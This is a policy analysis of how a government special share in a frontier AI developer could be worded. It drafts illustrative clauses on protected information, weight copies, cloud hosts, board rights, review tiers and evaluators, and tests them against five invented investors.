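In all three cases the government held ordinary shares, so it had a financial interest that the holder of a special share would lack. But the Renault case suggests that a special share could also be worse, because its holder can use a veto without spending money, while France had to find $1.3 billion to get its way.

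R Street calls the government's intervention at Granite City nearly identical to what France did at Renault. That overstates the similarity, because US Steel had agreed in advance that the government could stop it from idling this plant before a stated date. But the intervention does support R Street's concern, because Lutnick got what he wanted with a phone call and the government never had to issue a decision that anyone could challenge.

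R Street then asks whether an AI company's model outputs, content policies and release decisions would yield to government pressure in the same way. A special share limited to investors' access would not directly cover any of these, though an official could still use a delayed funding round to press for changes to them. China has taken small stakes in social media companies such as Weibo and Kuaishou, and few people think its motive was financial.

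The *Harvard Law Review* piece defends the US Steel share on the grounds that it resembles conditions CFIUS has imposed for years, and that the government can get such a share only if the company consents. It also finds golden shares more flexible than ordinary CFIUS agreements, which tend to impose fixed bans. With a share, the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular act. The piece concedes that such shares may only rarely be the right solution, because they offer too little protection in the riskiest deals and may deter the safest ones.

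The argument from flexibility is good, because a veto, unlike a ban on all foreign observers, lets the government approve a harmless one. The argument from consent is weaker, because US Steel and Nippon Steel agreed to the share when the alternative was a presidential order prohibiting their deal. A developer that depended on government contracts or on permission to release its models could face similar pressure.

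The legal defence also applies less well to AI developers because it depends on section 721, which gives the President very wide powers over *foreign* acquisitions. If a developer has no foreign investor under review, the government can't use that section to demand a share and would need a new law or a voluntary deal. According to the piece, the US Steel terms don't affect any constitutional right that courts have extended to companies. An AI developer might have a better case under the First Amendment if an official used the veto to influence its models' output.

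A developer would find it hard to prove that an official had pressured it by phone. The charter could help by requiring the government to put every refusal in writing, with a reason connected to the investor's access, and by treating a late answer as consent. An official could still call the chief executive, but could no longer block a funding round by failing to reply.

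## How would the three triggers be worded for a frontier AI developer?

A charter could require the developer to get the government's written consent before giving anyone a copy of its best models' weights. It could also require 30 days' notice before a foreign investor gets a board seat, a say in certain decisions or access to technical secrets, so that the government has time to object. The wording that follows is an illustration, because nobody appears to have published a draft of such a clause.

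Of the current American proposals, Senator Sanders's plan comes closest to a veto. American Action Forum quotes him as wanting the government to use its votes and board seats to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Those votes would come with half of each company's stock, so his plan needs no list of triggers.

### Protected information

> "Protected information" means any of the following that is not public:
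>
> - the weights of a protected model
> - training code and methods that would materially help another developer build a comparable model
> - the design of an unreleased model
> - security plans for these items, and known weaknesses in their security
> - outputs of a protected model, if the Company lets the recipient train a competing model on them
>
> It does not include ordinary paid use of a released model, financial results, or news of a milestone without technical detail.
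>
> A "protected model" is the Company's most capable model, any model that was its most capable in the past two years, or any model in training that the Company expects to become its most capable.

The US rule on critical technologies covers only information that is "necessary" to make the technology. Very little would pass that test in AI, because a developer that doesn't know a rival's method can often get the same result with more computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reports that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing. A leaked method could therefore save a rival a lot of money without being "necessary" under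 the rule.

"Materially help" fits AI better, but it is the vaguest phrase in the clause, and lawyers would argue about it. The charter could reduce disputes by listing examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort methods into those for training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. They leave out general knowledge that is already public.

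The illustrative definition also leaves out raw training data. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), notes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from firms that also sell to others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) would in principle protect every stage from the data onwards, though it expects attackers to target the finished weights first. A security team has good reason to protect every stage, but each item added to a veto is something else the company has to ask the government about.

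The charter must also specify who decides which models count. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state hackers, lets each organisation designate its own "covered models". That suits a voluntary standard, but a company could escape a veto by designating none. The illustrative clause instead selects models by their rank within the company. It could miss a small model with one dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws, so the company and the government should be able to add models by agreement.

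Thiergart and colleagues also count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival can use them to copy the model. The clause covers outputs only when the company lets the recipient use them to train a competing model, so it does not apply to ordinary subscribers.

### Holding a copy of the weights

> A person has a "usable copy" of the weights if that person can read or export them, or has an encrypted copy and the means to decrypt it. A partial or compressed copy counts if everything the person has received adds up to more than 1% of the storage size of the full weights.

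RAND's study sets out five levels of security. At the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, even authorised staff must use restricted software instead of reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. A customer who sends text to a model and gets text back has much less access, and the clause doesn't treat that customer as holding a copy.

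Some kinds of access fall in between. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight on request. One request is harmless, but someone who makes enough of them gets the whole model, so the clause adds up what each person receives. RAND suggests that researchers could run any code they like on a secure server if its total output stayed below a limit such as 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model, which is within the clause's limit.

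The limit has to be low because an imperfect copy can still be useful to a thief. Models still work fairly well when each weight takes up only 4 bits, and RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A 4-bit copy of a one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight would take up 250 gigabytes, while the 1% limit would stop a recipient at 10 gigabytes. RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be much use, but it says this could change, so the charter should let the two sides revise the limit.

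### Cloud hosts

A cloud company that stores only encrypted weights, without the keys, can't use them. But most hosts also run the model. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, developers tend to train models on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters but serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres. The same weights may stay there through millions of requests.

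Ordinary encryption doesn't protect weights while a chip is using them, but *confidential computing* is meant to. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that this technique encrypts the chip's memory, restricts what can go in and out, and lets the hardware prove that it is running approved code.

But it doesn't fully protect a developer from its host. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products don't claim to resist physical attacks, and the host owns the building and the machines. They add that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip itself. A determined host could probably extract the weights. If the clause covered everyone with that ability, the government would have a veto over all cloud hosting, so hosts need an exception.

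> A host that stores or runs a protected model for the Company does not have a usable copy if:
>
> - the Company alone controls the decryption keys
> - the model runs on machines that no other customer uses
> - the host uses confidential computing wherever its hardware allows
> - the contract forbids the host to read, copy or move the weights, and lets the Company inspect

The rule about separate machines comes from RAND's third security level, and it could be expensive when demand is high. RAND requires confidential computing only at its fourth level. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the blogger attacksurfaceai puts frontier companies at roughly the third level, so requiring confidential computing without exception might disqualify many existing hosts.

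The exception accepts some risk, but that seems better than having officials approve each data centre, at least for American hosts, which have a lot to lose if they are caught stealing from a customer. A host under foreign control should go through the 30-day procedure even if it meets the conditions. A customer that runs the model in its own data centre with its own keys has a usable copy, so it needs written consent.

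### Board rights

> A "board right" is a right to sit on or observe the Company's board, a committee of the board, or any other body that controls the Company, appoints its directors or can overrule them. A right to choose or remove a member of any of these bodies is also a board right. A right counts even if the investor has never used it. An investor also has a board right if one of its own directors or employees sits on such a body, whoever appointed that person. A right to vote at a shareholders' meeting is not a board right.

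The second item would have covered Microsoft's unused right to appoint a director to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. It also covers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The clause includes removal because an investor with a special right to remove trustees could influence the Trust without holding a seat. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune an argument from Harvard Law that Wall Street can veto Anthropic's safety mission. If investors used their ordinary votes to do this, only a limit on votes would help.

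The sentence about directors and employees deals with cases like that of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. Without the last sentence, anyone who owned a voting share would have a board right, because shareholders normally elect and remove directors.

Observers should be treated like directors because they see the same presentations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list presentations to a company's leadership among the places where secret methods can be found. They also report that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. If the government is worried about one observer, it could consent on condition that the observer leaves the room for technical items, which would burden the investor less than a refusal.

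### Decisions

The US rule lists nine kinds of decision. Most of them are too broad for a veto over a single company.

| Decision in the US rule | In the clause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, sales and contracts | No | Large customers discuss these all the time |
| Supply arrangements | No | The clause covers computing power separately |
| Strategy and business development | No | Almost anything could qualify |
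| Research and development | Yes | It determines what the next model can do |
| Manufacturing locations | No | Models don't come from a factory |
| Access to sensitive technology and data | Yes | An investor could let others in |
| Physical security and cybersecurity | Yes | An investor could weaken them or learn the gaps |
| Handling of personal data | No | Privacy is a separate problem |
| Strategic partnerships | In part | They matter here if the partner gets protected information |

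Frontier developers also make important decisions that aren't on the US list, including whether to start a large training run, when to release a model and how to divide computing power.

> A "decision right" is a right to approve, veto or be consulted on:
>
> - the research budget or the location of research
> - who receives protected information, including through a partnership
> - the security of protected information
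> - a training run that will use more than half as much computing power as the Company's largest so far
> - the release of a protected model, or its use to automate the Company's own research
> - the division of computing power among training, research, safety testing and customers
>
> It does not include ordinary voting, or a power to block dilution or the sale of the whole Company.

The training threshold is relative so that it keeps up with the company's models. Computing power is on the list because an investor with a say over it could move chips from safety testing to serving paying customers.

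A trigger that applies only when a model is released would often come too late. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as models learn to do AI research, developers will get more value from using them internally than from selling access. An investor with a say over internal use could then influence the next generation of models before the public knows about the current one.

Decisions about security belong on the list even though they don't concern any particular model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation of frontier AI should cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret methods and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. An investor that helped set the security budget could weaken both protections.

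The clause is narrower than the US definition of "involvement" because it counts only rights, which a lawyer can find in a contract. The Code of Federal Regulations extends "involvement" to any "ability to participate", which in a charter might cover a founder asking a shareholder's opinion over lunch. An influential investor with no formal right would not set off this trigger, but if the founder revealed a training method to that investor, the rule on protected information would still apply.

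### Three tiers and a voting limit

The clause has three tiers because a single procedure for every event would be either too slow for harmless deals or too loose for dangerous ones.

| Tier | What brings it into play | What the Company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | An American investor gets a board right, a decision right or protected information other than a usable copy of the weights | Tell the government within ten days |
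| Notice only | A foreign investor passes 5% of any class of shares | Tell the government within ten days of learning of it |
| Notice only | A host or outside evaluator uses an exception | Tell the government within ten days |
| Silence means consent | A foreign investor, or anyone it nominates, gets a board right, a decision right or protected information other than a usable copy of the weights | Give notice and wait 30 days, then go ahead unless the government has objected in writing |
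| Written consent | Anyone outside the Company gets a usable copy of the weights | Wait for the government to agree in writing |

"Foreign" could keep the meaning it had in the CFIUS rules on the day the company issued the share, so that later changes to those rules wouldn't move investors between tiers.

The words "anyone it nominates" respond to a method that RAND describes. An investor gains leverage over a company through funding that looks harmless, then promotes a collaboration with another institution. That institution gets access to the company's systems without owning any shares, and the company may never realise what has happened.

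Thirty days should be long enough for the government's review. CFIUS already has to answer a short-form declaration in that time. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a blog post by scenarica, reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government preview frontier models for up to 30 days before launch. If officials can examine a new model in that time, they can also review an observer agreement. They could still extend the deadline by repeatedly asking for more information, so the charter should allow only one such request. It should also keep the clock running during a government shutdown.

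The government's silence would be enough to let the company share training methods, but not weights. A method helps only those with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, while someone with a copy of the weights can run the model almost at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods are more valuable than any single model, because the recipient can reuse them in every later model. But the government would have 30 days to stop a briefing before it took place. One notice could cover a series of briefings on stated subjects, so that the company didn't have to wait a month before every call.

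Under the written-consent tier, officials can block a copy by not replying. That is tolerable because copies for outsiders should be rare. RAND already recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, even within the company. The consent requirement needn't delay a funding round, because the investor can buy its shares first and receive the copy later if the government agrees.

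None of these access rules would affect a foreign investor that simply bought a lot of votes, so the clause needs a backstop.

> A foreign investor, together with anyone acting with it, may not cast more than 15% of the votes without consent. Votes above the limit do not count until the government has had 30 days' notice and has not objected.

BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce use the same 15% figure for foreign shareholders. Suspending the extra votes is gentler than forcing the investor to sell, and it works for shares the investor bought on the stock market without the company's involvement.

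### Evaluators, auditors and government testers

Outside experts who test a model for dangerous abilities or check the company's security may need more access than any investor. RAND's third security level calls for an elite outside team to try to break in, with access to the system's design and code. Without an exception, a developer would need the government's permission to follow this advice.

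> An evaluator, auditor or government tester may receive protected information, and may work with the weights, without consent if (a) it has no stake in the Company or a competitor, and no investor chose it; (b) the work has a stated purpose and an end date; (c) the Company knows who is doing the work and logs what they do; (d) the weights stay on systems that the Company controls; and (e) it gives no protected information to anyone else. It may publish its safety findings if they contain no protected information.

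A text interface is too limited for some of this work. RAND notes that popular software for studying how a model works internally needs full access to the weights. It suggests an isolated network where people can use the weights freely but can't connect to anything outside or carry electronic devices in or out. This is expensive and hard to offer to many evaluators at once, but it allows deep testing without letting a copy of the weights leave.

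The rules on named people and end dates follow the principle of "least privilege", which the Google DeepMind paper recommends for the company's own staff. Each person gets only the access the job requires, for only as long as it takes. Outsiders can be a weak point even when they are honest. The blogger attacksurfaceai describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The blogger does not describe any theft of the model's weights, but the same mistake with deeper access could be far worse.

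The government should be told which evaluators a company uses but should not be able to veto them. Otherwise, an administration that wanted a model released quickly might block the evaluator most likely to find a problem.

The US government said in 2026 that a multi-agency task force would test frontier models before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It makes no sense for the government to ask itself for consent, but its testers can lose a copy of the weights as easily as anyone else. The special share should therefore leave the company free to refuse if they want to copy the weights to their own computers.

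### Keeping the veto narrow

A list that includes training runs, releases and computing power could tempt officials to treat those decisions as their own. The charter should therefore rule that out:

> Nothing in this article requires consent to the Company's own decision to train, price, sell or release a model, except a decision to publish the weights of a protected model.

The government can use this sentence to stop an investor from getting a say over a release date, but not to choose the date. Sanders might find that far too weak.

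The clause's broadest power is over the publication of weights, because it lets the government decide whether a company's best model becomes open. Publishing weights gives everyone a usable copy, so the rule on copies would mean very little if publication were exempt. But a developer that publishes its models as a matter of policy would have good reason to reject a special share on these terms.

The R Street Institute warns that government ownership of technology companies leads to cronyism. A veto could too, because officials could object to one investor but not to its rival. The government should therefore have to publish the number of objections each year, in addition to giving a written reason for each one.

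Notices to the government create a smaller problem. If each notice described the training method an investor was about to learn about, the government would collect company secrets that spies would want. A notice should name the investor, the right and the general subject, but leave out the technical content.

### Five invented parties

Suppose four private foreign investors and an American cloud host want to deal with a developer that has adopted the clause.

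- Party A buys 3% of the shares, sends an observer to board meetings and gets technical briefings.
- Party B buys 12% of the shares, all non-voting, with no special rights.
- Party C is an index fund with 8% of the shares and votes.
- Party D has 26% of the shares and votes but no board seat.
- Party E is a cloud host with no shares. It runs the model and meets the conditions for hosts.

The government has good reason to review A, which will learn secrets, and D, which could swing important votes. It has little reason to delay B or C. It should know about E but doesn't need to approve it. The table compares the clause with thresholds of 10% and 25% of all shares, with wrong results in bold.

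| Party | Best result | Clause | 10% of shares | 25% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3%, observer and briefings | Consent | Consent | **Nothing** | **Nothing** |
| B: 12%, non-voting | No consent | Notice only | **Consent** | Nothing |
| C: 8%, index fund | No consent | Notice only | Nothing | Nothing |
| D: 26% of the votes, no seat | Consent | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| E: cloud host, no shares | Notice | Notice only | **Nothing** | **Nothing** |
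| Wrong results | | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The 10% threshold misclassifies B because it counts shares rather than votes. If it counted votes, B would be at zero and only the errors on A and E would remain. Changing the percentage would not sensibly fix those, because a threshold low enough to cover A would also cover the index fund, and E has no shares to count. The 25% threshold does better than the 10% one only because none of the five has a large block of votes just below 25%.

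The clause gives the right result for D only because of the voting limit. It would also wrongly require written consent for E if "usable copy" included every machine that runs the model.

The clause was written with these parties in mind, so its perfect score isn't very impressive. It scores much worse if one fact about each party changes.

| Changed fact | Result under the clause | Wording that causes the error |
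|---|---|---|
| A gives up its rights, but the founder secretly briefs it by phone | Missed, because nobody gives notice | The clause relies on the Company to report |
| B also provides most of the developer's revenue | Missed, apart from a notice about its shares | A decision right must be a formal right |
| C grows from 8% to 16% | Delayed needlessly | The voting limit has no exemption for passive funds |
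| D splits its stake between two funds with 13% each and hides their agreement | Missed, apart from notices about their shares | The government must prove that the funds are "acting with" each other |
| E opens its machines and extracts the weights | Missed until it is too late | The host exception relies on hardware that may not resist physical attack |

Better wording could fix the errors for B and C. The charter could treat a foreign shareholder as having a decision right if it provides more than a quarter of the company's revenue, which would have covered G42 when it was Cerebras's main customer. It could also let an index fund go above 15% if the fund promised not to seek a board seat or technical information.

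A limit of 10% of the votes would stop D's trick, since each fund has 13%. But a lower limit would affect more ordinary funds, and D could respond by splitting its stake among three funds. For A and E, the wording matters less than whether anyone checks compliance. The company could log its technical briefings and inspect its host's machines, but a founder could still hide a phone call by not logging it.
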